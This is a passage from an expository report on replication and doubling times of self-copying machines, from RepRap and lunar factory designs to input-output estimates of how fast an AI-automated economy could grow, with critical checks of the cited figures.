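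RepRap's other vitamin parts included threaded steel rods, belts, a brass nozzle and a power supply. The machine also needed a computer to turn designs into instructions. The team chose cheap parts that were available worldwide, and most came from ordinary hardware shops. People bought these parts, assembled the machine and adjusted it.

Bowyer intended this reliance on people. He reasoned that machines are good at making accurate parts but clumsy at assembly, which people do easily. He compared the arrangement to flowers and bees, in that people help the printer reproduce and it makes them useful objects in return. The first known buyers of a complete set of parts printed on someone else's RepRap paid with a case of beer.

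Jones and colleagues also ask why a machine on Earth should have to be autotrophic when nearly every species depends on others. This is a good argument for a design meant to spread quickly among hobbyists, since help is plentiful and cheap. It does not apply to a system meant to outgrow the rest of the economy, which would eventually need more help than the economy could provide.

At the start of 2008 there were four RepRaps. Two and a half years later, Jones and colleagues estimated that there were about 4,500 machines derived from the design. That is 10.1 doublings in 30 months, or one about every three months. But the estimate included an unknown number of printers that companies and hobbyists had made by other methods, such as laser cutting. Those printers could print parts for a RepRap but not a significant share of their own. The three-month doubling time therefore covers all methods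 of manufacture, and the doubling time from self-copying alone is unknown.

Each new printer needed someone who wanted it, had the other parts and was willing to put it together, and this need, rather than printing speed, held growth back. Mendel produces about 19 millilitres of finished object an hour, so a set of its printed parts takes about 58 hours. A printer running continuously could make 37 sets in three months, but the number of machines only doubled in that time.

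RepRap depended heavily on outside suppliers. The population estimate's lower limit of 3,000 came from sales of electronics kits, and each printer also needs at least four motors, three to position the print head and the object and one to feed the plastic. The 4,500 machines therefore used at least 18,000 motors, which existing factories could easily supply. Ten more doublings would have required about 18 million motors, and another ten about 19 billion. At three months per doubling, these twenty doublings would take five years. Long before then, motor factories would have had to expand as fast as the printer population, and the printers could not build those factories.

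### Copying time and feedstock

The robots and the printer take from about two minutes to more than two days to make a copy, depending largely on how much of the work the machine has to do.

| Machine | Feedstock | Time per copy | What the demonstration reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEGO robot | Four pieces with motors, electronics and program | 135 seconds | Copies that could make copies |
| Cornell cubes | Four motorised cubes | 2.5 minutes | One copy |
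| Columbia bars | Six motorised bars | about 10 minutes | A copy lacking one bar |
| MIT robot | Eight modules | at least 42 minutes | One copy |
| Xenobots | Living frog cells | days | Second generation |
| RepRap (Mendel) | Plastic filament, motors, electronics and hardware | about 58 hours for printing alone | Thousands of printers, generations unknown |

RepRap's printing takes about 1,500 times as long as the LEGO robot's whole cycle, even though the printer receives refined plastic and ready-made motors. Starting from ore would take far longer. Freitas and Merkle suggest that a typical machine shop or industrial park would take months to a year to replicate. If turning ore into the LEGO robot's four pieces took three months, the 135 seconds of assembly would be less than a fifty-thousandth of the total. The LEGO robot's speed is therefore evidence of how fast assembly can be, but it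 is almost no evidence of how fast a system could grow from raw materials.

A longer cycle also creates a financial problem. If each doubling takes months to a year, a millionfold expansion takes about 2 to 20 years. Freitas and Merkle doubted that investors would pay skilled people to operate the seed remotely for that long when the resulting factory might be nearly obsolete by then.

The LEGO robot can assemble a working copy of itself, and the copy can do the same. RepRap can shape many of its own parts from bulk material. But none of these robots or printers has made a motor or a chip for its copy, refined its own feedstock, or kept multiplying without people to supply it.

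A system without people would also have to clear its own jams. In the theoretical 19-machine design in *Mechanical Self-replication*, many of the machines depend on one another, so a single jam can stop the whole mechanism. Running several machines in parallel could help, but only to a limited extent, because those that sort blocks and read instructions are too closely linked. In a physical test, Smith and colleagues walked the MIT robot back and forth and found a failure rate of 7.1 per cent, mainly because the robot could not detect a failed step. If every step carried that risk, the robot would have a 48 per cent chance of taking ten steps in a row without a failure. A factory that starts from ore would have far more than ten steps, so it would need spare machines, stocks of parts between stages and reliable ways to detect and repair faults.

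## Engineering designs for complete self-replicating factories

Engineers have designed several factories meant to copy themselves from raw rock, but nobody has built one. The designs range from a 100-tonne plant on the Moon to a machine smaller than a bacterium. Their doubling times also vary widely, and some designers chose a figure rather than calculating it.

### The NASA lunar factory

The fullest design came out of a ten-week NASA summer study in 1980. Freitas and Merkle trace it to a workshop the year before, where a working group asked how long a 100-tonne factory on the Moon would need to make a million tonnes of solar cells. The factory would need 6,000 years with a fixed output, but less than 20 if it copied itself first. The leaders of the summer study planned to avoid self-replication because it was controversial. In the third week Robert Frosch, the head of NASA, joined the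 discussions and insisted that someone work on it, and four participants formed a separate team.

Their factory starts as a 100-tonne seed. It unpacks over a year into a disc 120 metres across and needs about 1.7 megawatts of power. Freitas and Gilbreath give these estimates for its subsystems:

| Subsystem | Work | Mass (tonnes) | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio beacons | Tell mobile robots where they are | 1 | – |
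| Five paving robots | Melt levelled soil into basalt slabs with focused sunlight | 12 | up to 10 kW |
| Mining robots | Dig and haul soil, level ground, return waste | 4.4 | up to 10 kW |
| Chemical processing | Separates soil into elements and makes process chemicals | 15.3 to 76.4 | 380 kW to 11 MW |
| Fabrication | Makes parts, wire and electronics | 0.1 to 20.4 | 0.3 to 345 kW |
| Assembly, storage and transport | Joins parts, installs and repairs machines | 6.1 to 7.2 | 56 to 76 kW |
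| Central computer | Directs the work | 2.2 | 37 kW |
| Solar canopy | Supplies the power | 22 | – |

The mining robots strip soil from a ring-shaped pit around the factory and tip it into hoppers. In the chemical sector, an electric field sorts the powdered minerals, and hydrofluoric acid turns their metals and silicon into fluorides, which are easier to separate. Sodium then removes the fluorine. The fabrication sector casts parts in iron, aluminium, magnesium and molten basalt and finishes them with lasers. It also has a 7-tonne chip plant that draws 20 kilowatts. Robots assemble the parts and carry the finished machines to the rim of the disc-shaped factory, which grows outward. The solar canopy, a roof of cells three or four metres above the floor, grows with it.

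The team estimated that a full description of the seed would take 272 billion bits (34 gigabytes), which now fits on a cheap memory card.

### The assumed year

The team assumed that the factory would copy itself in one year, a "strawman" or trial figure to design around rather than a calculated result. It also assumed a mass of 100 tonnes, because NASA could plausibly land that much and earlier studies had used similar figures. It then worked out how large each machine would have to be to meet the one-year target.

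The mass of the mining robots, for example, is calculated from an assumed replication time of one year. To copy 100 tonnes in that time, the factory has to dig up about 4,000 tonnes of soil, or 0.127 kilograms a second. A round trip between pit and factory takes eight hours, allowing for repairs and other jobs, so the robots together must carry about 3,700 kilograms per trip. A loader needs to weigh about 1.2 times its load to avoid tipping over, so the robots must weigh about 4,400 kilograms in total. A two-year target would halve this to 2,200 kilograms.

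The team could still check whether machines that met the target would weigh about 100 tonnes in total. The estimates add up to between 63 and 146 tonnes. At 146 tonnes, a factory that makes 100 tonnes a year would take nearly 18 months to copy itself. The power estimates range more widely, from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts. If the canopy turned 15 per cent of sunlight into electricity, as the team assumed for another of its designs, it would produce about 2.3 megawatts with the Sun overhead. That would cover the nominal 1.7 megawatts but only a fifth of the highest estimate.

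The year is also a working year, which the study's growth table counts as two calendar years, presumably because the Moon's surface is dark half the time. On that schedule, 512 factories would make about 51,000 tonnes a year after 20 calendar years. The study also gives a far larger figure, a million tonnes a year after ten working years, which assumes that every machine helps to build the next one as soon as it exists.

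### Full closure with 18 elements

Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had accepted importing some parts from Earth, known as vitamin parts. The NASA team aimed for full closure, with the factory making everything it needed, including computer chips. American industry uses 84 chemical elements, and some are so rare in lunar soil that the team estimated a factory able to extract them all would take 100 to 1,000 years to copy itself.

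It measured the problem by the extraction ratio R, the kilograms of soil that the factory must process for each kilogram of product. For a single element,

R = O / (E × I)

where O is the element's share of the product, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction that the process recovers. Lunar soil contains 14.4 parts per million of copper. If copper made up 1 per cent of a machine and the process recovered 93 per cent of it, R would be about 750. When a factory extracts the elements one after another from the same soil, the hardest one to supply sets R for the whole system.

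R, the kilograms of soil processed per kilogram of product, was 2,984 for the full range of American industrial materials and 45 for a list of 18 elements. The team used 40 as a working value. Reaching 90 per cent closure takes only 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product, so most of the digging is for the last few per cent.

To get down to 18 elements, the team first listed the materials for structures, electronics and furnace linings. It then added the chemicals needed to make those materials, and the chemicals needed to make those chemicals, until the list stopped growing. It also eliminated exotic ingredients. The usual way to make nitric acid needs platinum, so the factory instead passes air-like mixtures of nitrogen and oxygen through an electric spark, which converts at most 2.5 per cent of the gas. Iron oxide or powdered ceramic replaces the platinum or vanadium normally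 used to catalyse sulphuric acid production. The wiring is aluminium, insulated with spun basalt.

Hydrogen was the tightest constraint. A year's supply of soil yields about 200 kilograms of it, and the team allotted 39 per cent to water, 27 per cent to ammonia, most of the rest to acids and 5 per cent to losses. This left no reserve, so a major leak could endanger the whole system. The chips need at most a few kilograms of boron, but the team could not specify how to extract it without knowing more about the Moon's boron minerals. The team also did not study in depth how to purify silicon for chips.

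The check on parts was much weaker. To prove that the factory could make all its own parts, the team would have had to list every screw, spring and seal and show that the factory could make enough of each within the year. The team thought this would take tens of thousands of hours even for a simple system, and did not attempt it. It argued instead that most machines consist of the same few dozen kinds of part, such as bolts, shafts, springs and pipes, and that the factory could make each kind. But a factory that can make shafts may not be able to make them accurately or fast enough to replace its own.

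### Auxons

In 1995 the physicists Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt published a design for self-replicating machines, called auxons (from the Greek for "to grow"), that would work in deserts on Earth. As Freitas and Merkle describe it, the colony consists of robots 10 to 30 centimetres long, about one for every ten square metres, which run on an electrified grid of ceramic tracks among solar panels. Some robots dig soil, some carry it to kilns, and others shape the products into parts or assemble the parts. The population doubles every three to six months.

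The design relies on the ten most common elements in desert soil. The kilns separate them at up to 2,300 °C, using chemicals made from the same ten elements. Silicon takes oxygen from iron, magnesium and other metals and becomes quartz, which carbon then turns back into silicon. Hydrogen recovers the carbon, and electricity recovers the hydrogen. Bass reports in *Robot, Build Thyself* that industry had already tried the individual steps. Reynolds Metals, for example, had made aluminium with carbon in a pilot plant, but the process cost too much. Lackner and Wendt expected cheap solar power to solve the cost problem.

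This closes the loop only for the process chemicals. According to Freitas and Merkle, the design does not specify what the robots, furnaces, sensors or chip plant are made of, so nobody can check whether ten elements are enough. Hydrogen also leaks easily at 1,800 °C, as Lackner and Wendt admitted, and could explode in air. The NASA team had chosen acid partly because it works at much lower temperatures.

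Bass gives a doubling time of six months and says that a colony the size of a football field could cover the continent in ten years. These figures are inconsistent. At that rate, the colony would double twenty times in ten years and cover about 5,600 square kilometres, roughly the size of a large county. Covering North America would take about 32 doublings, or one every 3.7 months. That is within the published range of three to six months, so the area covered after ten years could be anything from a large county to the whole continent, depending on the doubling time.

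Lackner and Wendt told Bass they only wanted to show that the idea was not impossible. They looked for a law or bottleneck that would rule it out and found none, but they drew no blueprints for the robots.

### A lunar industry that starts crude

The NASA factory has to land with everything it needs to copy itself. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) instead proposes starting with equipment that cannot copy itself and improving it over six generations. The first shipment weighs 7.7 tonnes and includes five excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a solar-cell maker, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots that people on Earth control remotely. Together they use 64 kilowatts and make four kilograms of parts an hour.

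Because early lunar alloys would be poor, the second generation of machines is 2.5 times as heavy as the first for the same work, and its electronics come from Earth. The third generation is 1.5 times as heavy as the first, and later generations match the first. The Moon supplies 90 per cent of the electronics for the third generation and all of them by the sixth. Making all the electronics there matters because even tiny chips would become too expensive to launch from Earth within a few decades if the industry kept growing exponentially.

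Metzger and colleagues estimate that the whole process would take about 20 years. In one run of their spreadsheet model, landing 41 tonnes and working at full speed leads to 40,000 tonnes of machinery and 100,000 robots. In another, landing only 12 tonnes and working at half speed leads to 156 tonnes and 60 robots.

Both runs depend on how fast the printers work. The model assumes that each printer produces 0.5 kilograms an hour, whereas commercial machines at the time produced 0.10 to 0.15. At those speeds a generation could take as long as ten years. Extra printers help only up to a point, because the system has to copy them too. At 0.1 kilograms an hour for 70 per cent of the time, a 300-kilogram printer needs almost six months to print its own weight. Metzger and colleagues give about three months, which fits their smaller, 169-kilogram printer. They suggest printing moulds and casting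 the parts, which they think should easily reach one kilogram an hour.

The results are also sensitive to sunlight. If the machines have power for 40 per cent of the time instead of 70, growth over the six generations falls more than tenfold. Launch costs are low in all these cases, but these don't include the cost of developing the machines and paying the operators.

For the mature industry, Metzger and colleagues assume that output triples every year, a doubling time of 7.6 months. They warn that the first nation to control such an industry would have a perpetual lead over any other. If a second country started two years later, the first country's industry would stay nine times larger for as long as both kept tripling every year. The warning therefore holds only if the first country doesn't reach limits to its growth before the second does.

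### Vacuum tubes instead of chips

A factory could also avoid needing a chip plant by doing without chips. Ellery's *Space Exploration Through Self-Replication Technology Compensates for Discounting in Net Present Value* proposes lunar machines controlled by vacuum tubes, the glass devices that computers used before transistors. A factory could make the tubes from nickel, tungsten, glass and an iron alloy, though some of the metal would have to come from buried asteroid material.

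Using vacuum tubes limits computing power, because each tube does roughly the work of one transistor. Ellery therefore proposes wiring the tubes into small analogue neural networks. A circuit with two artificial neurons has steered a desktop rover around obstacles, a much simpler task than running a factory.

Ellery's group has tested some of the hardware. It built electric motors with printed cores of plastic and iron particles and made motor coils by a photographic printing process, but people still assembled the motors. In 2017 the group had not yet printed any electronics. Ellery expected a working prototype within six years and assumed that each machine on the Moon would make two copies every six months, a doubling time of 3.8 months. The six-month figure is not supported by a calculation of how long the machine would take to make its parts.

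Power is the other large item a lunar factory has to make for itself. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, suggests that machines could build nuclear reactors from lunar materials, modeled on Britain's early Magnox reactors. The paper is mainly about traces alien probes might have left, but it also treats self-replication as a near-term technology for humans.

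### The Autofac

The Autofac is a much smaller proposal for use on Earth. It is a metal box about a metre on each side, weighs 50 kilograms, and holds robot arms and miniature machine tools. An AI in a distant data centre controls it. Someone feeds in a 60-kilogram package of steel castings, electronics and other parts, and the Autofac builds a copy of itself in about a month. Each one makes at least seven copies before it wears out.

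Its designer, an engineer, began with an ordinary machine shop, which can make nearly all its own parts if it has steel, a machinist and enough time. The weight and price of the machines give an estimate of the labour needed to make them. Shrinking a 6,250-kilogram shop to a fifth of its length, width and height gives a 50-kilogram machine. The designer thinks everything except steel and lubricant could make up 2 per cent of the weight.

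People who knew machining objected that modern shops cut steel with carbide tools, which wear out and which the Autofac could not make. The designer replied that hardened steel tools also cut steel, and that the machine could soften, resharpen and reharden them. A critic pointed out that such steel contains uncommon metals too. Motors need special magnetic steel in thin, insulated sheets, which was a similar problem. Another reader asked whether each generation would be less accurate than the last. The designer had a better answer to this question, because toolmakers worked out between about 1750 and 1840 how to make precise tools with less precise ones.

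The remaining 2 per cent includes vitamin parts such as chips, circuit boards and camera sensors, and several critics thought these were much harder to supply than the steel.

One critic had worked for a company that spent more than ten years trying to automate its machining. The critic said machines there often ran unattended for six hours or more, but some needed frequent attention. People still had to deal with worn cutting tools and tangles of metal shavings. Better AI could solve that problem, but it would not supply the missing parts.

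Another objection was economic. Manufacturers use plastic and carbide because they are cheaper, so a machine that avoids them will be less efficient than the industry it competes with. The designer accepted that the Autofac had to produce more value than it consumed, but cared more about a short replication time. That may be a sensible trade if the simpler materials do make copying faster.

### Molecular assemblers

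The fastest designs work with individual molecules. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler imagined an assembler, a machine with a computer and a tiny arm that places reactive molecules exactly where they should bond. He estimated that it would contain about a billion atoms and could handle a million a second, so it would copy itself in about 17 minutes, slower than *V. natriegens* in rich broth. After ten hours, one assembler would become more than 68 billion.

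The copying time depends on the speed of the arm. Drexler based his estimate of that speed on the fastest enzymes, which process about a million molecules a second, and on small arms moving faster than large ones. Researchers can already move single atoms on a surface with the tip of a microscope, but far more slowly. At one atom per second, copying a machine of about a billion atoms would take 32 years.

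Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry for discovering carbon-60, argued in 2001 that assemblers could not work. A reaction involves many atoms around the bonding site, and Smalley thought an arm would need a finger to control each of them. He argued that the fingers would be too fat to fit and too sticky to release the atoms. Drexler replied in an exchange published in 2003 that the design had no such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry without them by holding whole molecules in the right position. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water and cannot make materials such as steel or silicon crystals. Drexler responded that assemblers would work without a solvent and use mechanical positioning to guide reactions.

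Ribosomes show that a machine can follow instructions to build at molecular scale. But Smalley was right that they make only a narrow range of materials. Showing that a dry mechanical system could build this way with diamond or metal would require experiments on each type of reaction. Even if the reactions all worked, their speed would still have to be measured.

Some of these designs also lack complete closure. Freitas and Merkle refer to a "broadcast architecture", in which assemblers receive their instructions from outside. This makes each one simpler and lets an operator stop them all by ending the broadcast. Drexler's assembler also needs a supply of suitable molecules, so assemblers in a desert could do little without a chemical industry to supply them.

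### How the doubling times compare

| Design | Seed | Power | Doubling time | Closure claimed | Basis of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA lunar factory | 100 tonnes | 1.7 MW | 1 working year, or 2 calendar years | All materials, parts and energy | Assumed |
| Auxons | About 500 robots on a football field | Sunlight | 3 to 6 months | Full, but shown only for process chemicals | Designers' estimate |
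| Metzger and colleagues | 7.7 tonnes at first, 12 to 41 in all | 64 kW at first | 7.6 months when mature | Full by the sixth generation | Model with an assumed printing speed |
| Ellery | – | – | 3.8 months | Nearly all, with tubes for chips | Assumed |
| Autofac | 50 kg | Mains supply | About a month | Steel parts and assembly | Scaled from a machine shop |
| Drexler's assembler | About 2 × 10^-17 kg | – | 17 minutes | Assembly from supplied molecules | Calculated from an assumed speed |

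As with the machines already built, the short times in the lower rows go with easier feedstock.

Paper studies can still expose mistakes before anything is built. The NASA team found that hydrogen would run short and removed platinum from the factory, and Metzger and colleagues learned that faster printing mattered more than lighter printers. Such calculations are good at finding materials that a design lacks but less reliable for estimating replication time, because they cover mainly the steps that the designer thought of. A real factory would also lose time to breakdowns, rejected parts, worn tools and the search for faults in newly assembled machines.

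The NASA team proposed a test in four stages. In the first, a robot would assemble a copy of itself from ready-made parts, and the copy would have to do the same. In the second, the system would also make other useful products. In the third, it would receive only metal bars, ingots and sheets, and in the fourth, only soil and ore. NASA's new leadership did not fund the programme after 1981. The LEGO robot has since passed a very simple version of the first test, but no machine has passed the third. Passing it would provide the first measured replication time for a system that makes all its own parts.

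## Growth rates calculated from national industrial accounts

Most of the factory designs had gaps because their designers never listed every part and the machines needed to make each one. An industrial economy can already make more factories, and governments publish records of what each industry buys, makes and owns. If machines did all the work people now do, the economy would be a self-replicating machine system, and one could calculate its doubling time from these records.

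The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output tables in the 1930s. A table might list the electricity, ore and machining that go into aluminium, and the aluminium that goes into aircraft. In 1945 Leontief used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he came within a couple of percentage points, according to *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving. Binder's series of posts *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) uses the US tables to calculate how fast an automated economy could grow.

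### A two-sector example

Besides the kinematic model, von Neumann devised a model of economic growth. *Von Neumann's growth model* (De Martino, Marinari and Romualdi, 2012) describes it as a system that gets nothing from outside. Each process turns fixed amounts of some goods into fixed amounts of others, and doubling the inputs doubles the output. The von Neumann growth rate is the fastest rate at which the output of all goods can grow together when all of it goes back into production. The same mathematics applies to a cell, with chemical reactions in place of industries, and the paper uses it to study the metabolism of *E. coli*.

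Suppose an economy has only two industries, machines and energy, with these invented figures:

- A machine factory needs one tonne of equipment to make one tonne of machinery a year.
- Each tonne of machinery takes 8 megawatt-hours (MWh) of energy to make.
- A power plant needs 25 kilograms of equipment for every MWh it generates in a year, and it uses a fifth of its output itself.
- A tenth of all equipment wears out each year.

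To make 1,000 tonnes of machinery a year, the factories need 1,000 tonnes of equipment and 8,000 MWh. The power plants have to generate 10,000 MWh to deliver that much, which takes another 250 tonnes of equipment. In total, 1,250 tonnes of equipment make 1,000 tonnes a year, or 80 per cent of their own mass. Replacing worn equipment uses up 10 per cent, so

r = 1,000/1,250 − 0.10 = 0.70 per year

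and the doubling time is 0.693/0.70, or just under a year.

If machinery took twice as much energy to make, the power plants would need 500 tonnes of equipment, and growth would slow to 0.57 per year, a doubling time of about 15 months. Running all the equipment for twice as many hours would have a much larger effect, because half as much equipment would give the same output. The growth rate r would rise to 1.5 per year, and the doubling time would fall to five and a half months.

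Growth also depends on how equipment is divided between factories and power plants. If the factories had 1,150 tonnes of equipment and the power plants only 100, there would be enough energy to make 400 tonnes of new machinery a year. After replacing 125 tonnes of worn equipment, the economy would grow by only 22 per cent a year. It would have to put most of its new equipment into power plants until it reached the best mix, which is four tonnes in factories for every tonne in power plants.

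For hundreds of industries, the calculation is

x = Ax + Dx + rKx

where x is the list of each industry's output. The table A gives the goods that each industry uses up per unit of output, K gives the buildings and equipment it needs, and D gives the share of these that wears out each year. Solving for the largest r gives the growth rate and the one mix of industries that can sustain it.

### Results from the 2017 US tables

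The calculation in *The AI Industrial Explosion* covers 398 industries and uses the 2017 tables, the latest detailed set. Separate records give the value of each industry's equipment and buildings and how quickly they wear out. Equipment typically loses 10 to 20 per cent of its value a year, and buildings 2 to 4 per cent. Binder also added public roads, water systems and power stations, which raised the total value from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

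He considered four levels of plant use. The lowest is the current level. "Full production" means no idle machines during existing shifts. "Emergency" means running day and night, as in wartime, with realistic stops for maintenance. The highest level has every plant running all 168 hours of the week, which no real plant could do.

Robots and computers then replace the workers. Binder assumes a robot body that costs $30,000 and can work nearly all the time. At $30 an hour, it does about $260,000 worth of work a year and pays for itself in six weeks. Its control software runs in a data centre, where a server with eight AI chips costs about $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling and power supply, and replaces about 130 workers. At $70,000 a year per worker, the server would pay for itself in about two and a half weeks, rather than the one week given in the series.

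The table shows growth rates per year, with doubling times in brackets.

| Use of plants | Free labour | Robots and computers at the assumed cost | Ten times that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.61 (14 months) | 0.56 (15 months) | 0.33 (25 months) |
| Full production | 0.77 (11 months) | 0.72 (12 months) | 0.42 (20 months) |
| Emergency | 0.85 (10 months) | 0.79 (10.6 months) | 0.46 (18 months) |
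| 168 hours a week | 1.38 (6 months) | 1.26 (7 months) | 0.69 (12 months) |

The main result is an emergency growth rate of 0.788 per year before rounding, with robots and computers at the assumed cost. In the table, a tenfold increase in the cost of replacing labour raises the doubling time from 10.6 months to 18. This doesn't support Binder's statement that even such an increase would not significantly change the growth rate. The cost could also be more than ten times the assumed value, because the plausible range for the computing needed to match a human brain spans a factor of 10,000.

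At the assumed cost, though, making robots would take only 1.4 per cent of output, while construction would take 19.5 per cent and machinery 17.1 per cent, compared with 1.1 per cent for machinery today. A robot can pay for itself in six weeks, but the economy takes more than ten months to double because it also has to copy the steelworks, power stations and buildings that robots depend on.

The calculation assumes that machines wear out at the same rate however many hours they run. If wear increased in proportion to output, the emergency rate would fall by about 0.025 and the highest rate by about 0.09, so this assumption has little effect on the results.

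Binder also calculated free-labour rates for 18 countries from simpler tables with 45 industries. Excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data were unreliable, the doubling times range from about a year in France to 1.8 years in Germany, with the United States at 1.3 years. The 18 countries do not include China, the largest manufacturer.

### How much physical work machines can do

All these rates assume that machines do all the work, including physical work, and by late 2026 they were far from doing so. Binder wrote in August 2026 that robots could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes using ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Language models could control robot arms and fly drones. But he noted that the economy had few autonomous robots. The Epoch AI figures given earlier imply an output of only about 17,000 humanoid robots a year.

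Binder thinks the main obstacle is control rather than hardware. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but engineers had to program every movement in advance. People have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material, build underwater and perform surgery. If a person can do skilled work through a machine, an AI with the same abilities should be able to do it too. This is a good argument that suitable machines can exist, but it doesn't show that an AI could run a steelworks or repair a chip plant without help, and no one has demonstrated either.

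### Delays, fuel and consumption

In the two-sector example, new equipment starts work as soon as it exists. If it takes L years to start, the economy has to commit more resources now to have the same equipment in service later. The growth rate is then the solution of

(r + 0.10) × 1.25 × e^(rL) = 1

where 1.25 is the tonnes of equipment needed to make one tonne a year. With no delay, r is 0.70 as before. With a delay of six months it falls to 0.52, and the doubling time rises from 12 months to 16. Delays cost more at high growth rates because an economy that doubles every year loses a whole doubling on each item that waits a year.

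Construction delays also lower the growth rate calculated for the US. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a six-month delay for buildings reduces the emergency rate from 0.79 to 0.68, and a two-year delay reduces it to 0.49. The average delay is about half the construction time, because the last materials arrive shortly before a building opens. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years.

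Binder also doubled the cost of mining to allow for poorer ores and a move away from fossil fuels, which lowers the emergency rate to 0.70. Adding delays of six months for buildings and one month for equipment lowers it to 0.59, a doubling time of 14 months. His allowance for the move away from fossil fuels looks too small, however, because he estimates a rate of 0.45 for a fully electric economy running on solar power and batteries, even without the delays.

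The rates so far assume that the economy reinvests all its output. If people consume some of it, as in a standard economic model of saving, the rate falls from 0.59 to 0.32 per year, a doubling time of 26 months. Binder separately gives 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output. If growth is proportional to reinvestment, half of 0.79 gives 21 months and half of 0.59 gives 28, so the 20-month figure seems to leave out the delays and the costlier mining.

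### Starting from today's economy

These rates apply to an economy that already has the best mix of industries. The US economy is more like the two-sector economy with too few power plants, because it makes plenty of consumer goods and services but relatively little machinery and metal. Binder modelled the transition with a simpler table of 71 industries and found that electricity generation would take about four years to double, then another two to double again. Over the first few years, the number of robots would rise from near zero to tens of millions.

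Among the industries that matter most, energy grows the slowest because it is already large and needs a lot of equipment. Machinery and metals can double within months because they start small. Energy doubles in 2.4 years if plants run day and night, no one consumes less, and new equipment starts work at once. If the economy instead saves half its output and new equipment takes six months to start work, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes 2.3.

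The time total output takes to double depends only weakly on the amount invested at the start. In a simpler version of the model, investors put a fixed share of today's output into a separate automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. Total output doubles in about five years if that share is 13 per cent, and in about 12 years if it is 0.1 per cent. As with the seed factories, a smaller start needs a few extra doublings to reach the same size.

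### Changing the production methods

Companies chose today's production methods when labour was expensive and borrowing was cheap. Binder expects an automated economy to grow considerably faster once it can change those methods. His central estimate in that case is a growth rate between 1 and 2 per year, or a doubling time of about four to eight months. The estimate assumes only technology that exists or has existed.

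The least speculative change is to stop building things that only serve workers, such as offices, drivers' cabs and payroll systems. This raises the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88 with delays included. The economy could also grow faster by bringing average plants closer to the best ones, building cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and using more robots with less equipment. A machine that lasts 30 years is a poor investment if the economy doubles every year, because for most of its working life it is a tiny part of the economy.

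Binder also looked at older production methods, using US tables that go back to 1947. The von Neumann growth rate with free labour more than halved over that period. As wages rose, factories replaced workers with machinery, which raised output per worker but also the amount of equipment to copy. A 1947 steel mill might therefore suit an economy with cheap robots better than a modern mill would. If each comparable good can be made by the best method from any of five years, and most of the other changes are also applied, the rate is about 1.7 to 1.8.

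This last result is much less certain than the one for 2017 methods. Only 97 of the 398 industries make goods similar enough to compare across the decades, and for many of those the comparison relies on prices adjusted for inflation rather than tonnes or kilowatt-hours. The estimate also assumes that permits take no time and that builders always match the fastest construction achieved so far.

### Simpler estimates

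In *The industrial explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar make two rough estimates with less data. The first divides the value of US manufacturers' buildings and equipment in 2022 ($5.4 trillion) by the value the manufacturers added that year ($2.6 trillion), which gives 2.1 years. The page prints both figures in billions and inverts the formula, showing yearly output divided by capital.

Strictly, 2.1 years is a replication time. If new equipment starts work immediately, the growth rate is 2.6/5.4, or 0.48 per year, and the doubling time is 1.4 years, ignoring wear. Davidson and Hadshar make other adjustments. They leave out labour, which is about half the cost of making equipment, but expect day-and-night operation to more than make up for this. Better management by AI might shorten the time by a further factor of two to four. They conclude that the doubling time would be about a year or less.

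Their second estimate is of how long a robot would take to pay for itself. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive would earn $240,000 a year, so it would repay a cost of $100,000 in five months. This formula is also printed upside down; it should be the cost divided by the yearly earnings.

Davidson and Hadshar revise the five-month estimate upward for two reasons. First, the price of a robot includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that makes it, because the owner spreads that cost over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots has to double in one year, the new factory has to pay for itself ten times as fast. Second, new factories take one to two years to build. These problems raise the estimate to between one and two years, and cheap AI labour then lowers it to about a year. They give this method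 less weight than the first. At the end of the appendix they describe the likely doubling time as "a few years", which is longer than either estimate.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also bases its reasoning on payback time, but notes that outside investment could make the number of robots grow faster than their own earnings would allow. This could well happen early on, while robot makers can buy parts from existing suppliers, but it can't continue once they need more parts than those suppliers can make.

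An earlier model, by Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, gives a similar doubling time for a different reason. Once machines can do all jobs, its growth rate is

r = (a + s × p) / (1 − k − s)

Here a is the yearly improvement in general technology, 0.01, and p is the rate at which computer prices fall. Hanson assumes that these prices halve every two years, which makes p 0.347. The share of output due to labour and computers, s, is 0.27, and the share due to other capital, k, is 0.5. The resulting growth rate is 0.45 per year, which doubles output in 18 months, compared with 16 years before automation. If people keep enough jobs that a fifth of labour's former share remains human, the doubling time is 27 months.

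If computer prices stopped falling, p would be zero and r would be only 0.01/0.23, or 4.3 per cent a year, the same as before automation. Growth in Hanson's model depends on machines getting cheaper, because doubling all the machines less than doubles output. In Binder's model it doubles output, so growth can continue without new technology. Hanson also leaves out wear and delays. The two results therefore support each other less than their similar doubling times suggest.

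| Calculation | What it assumes | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| US industries, best mix | 2017 methods, emergency hours, everything reinvested | 10.6 months |
| The same with delays and costlier mining | As above | 14 months |
| The same with standard saving as well | Part of output goes to consumption | 26 months |
| Half reinvested | Probably no delays or costlier mining | 20 months |
| US energy supply, today's mix | 2017 methods | about 4 years, then about 2 |
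| Adapted methods, best mix | Existing or older technology, everything reinvested | 4 to 8 months |
| *The industrial explosion* | Today's physical technology with abundant AI labour | about a year |
| Hanson | Computer prices keep halving every two years | 18 months |

### Tasks that resist automation

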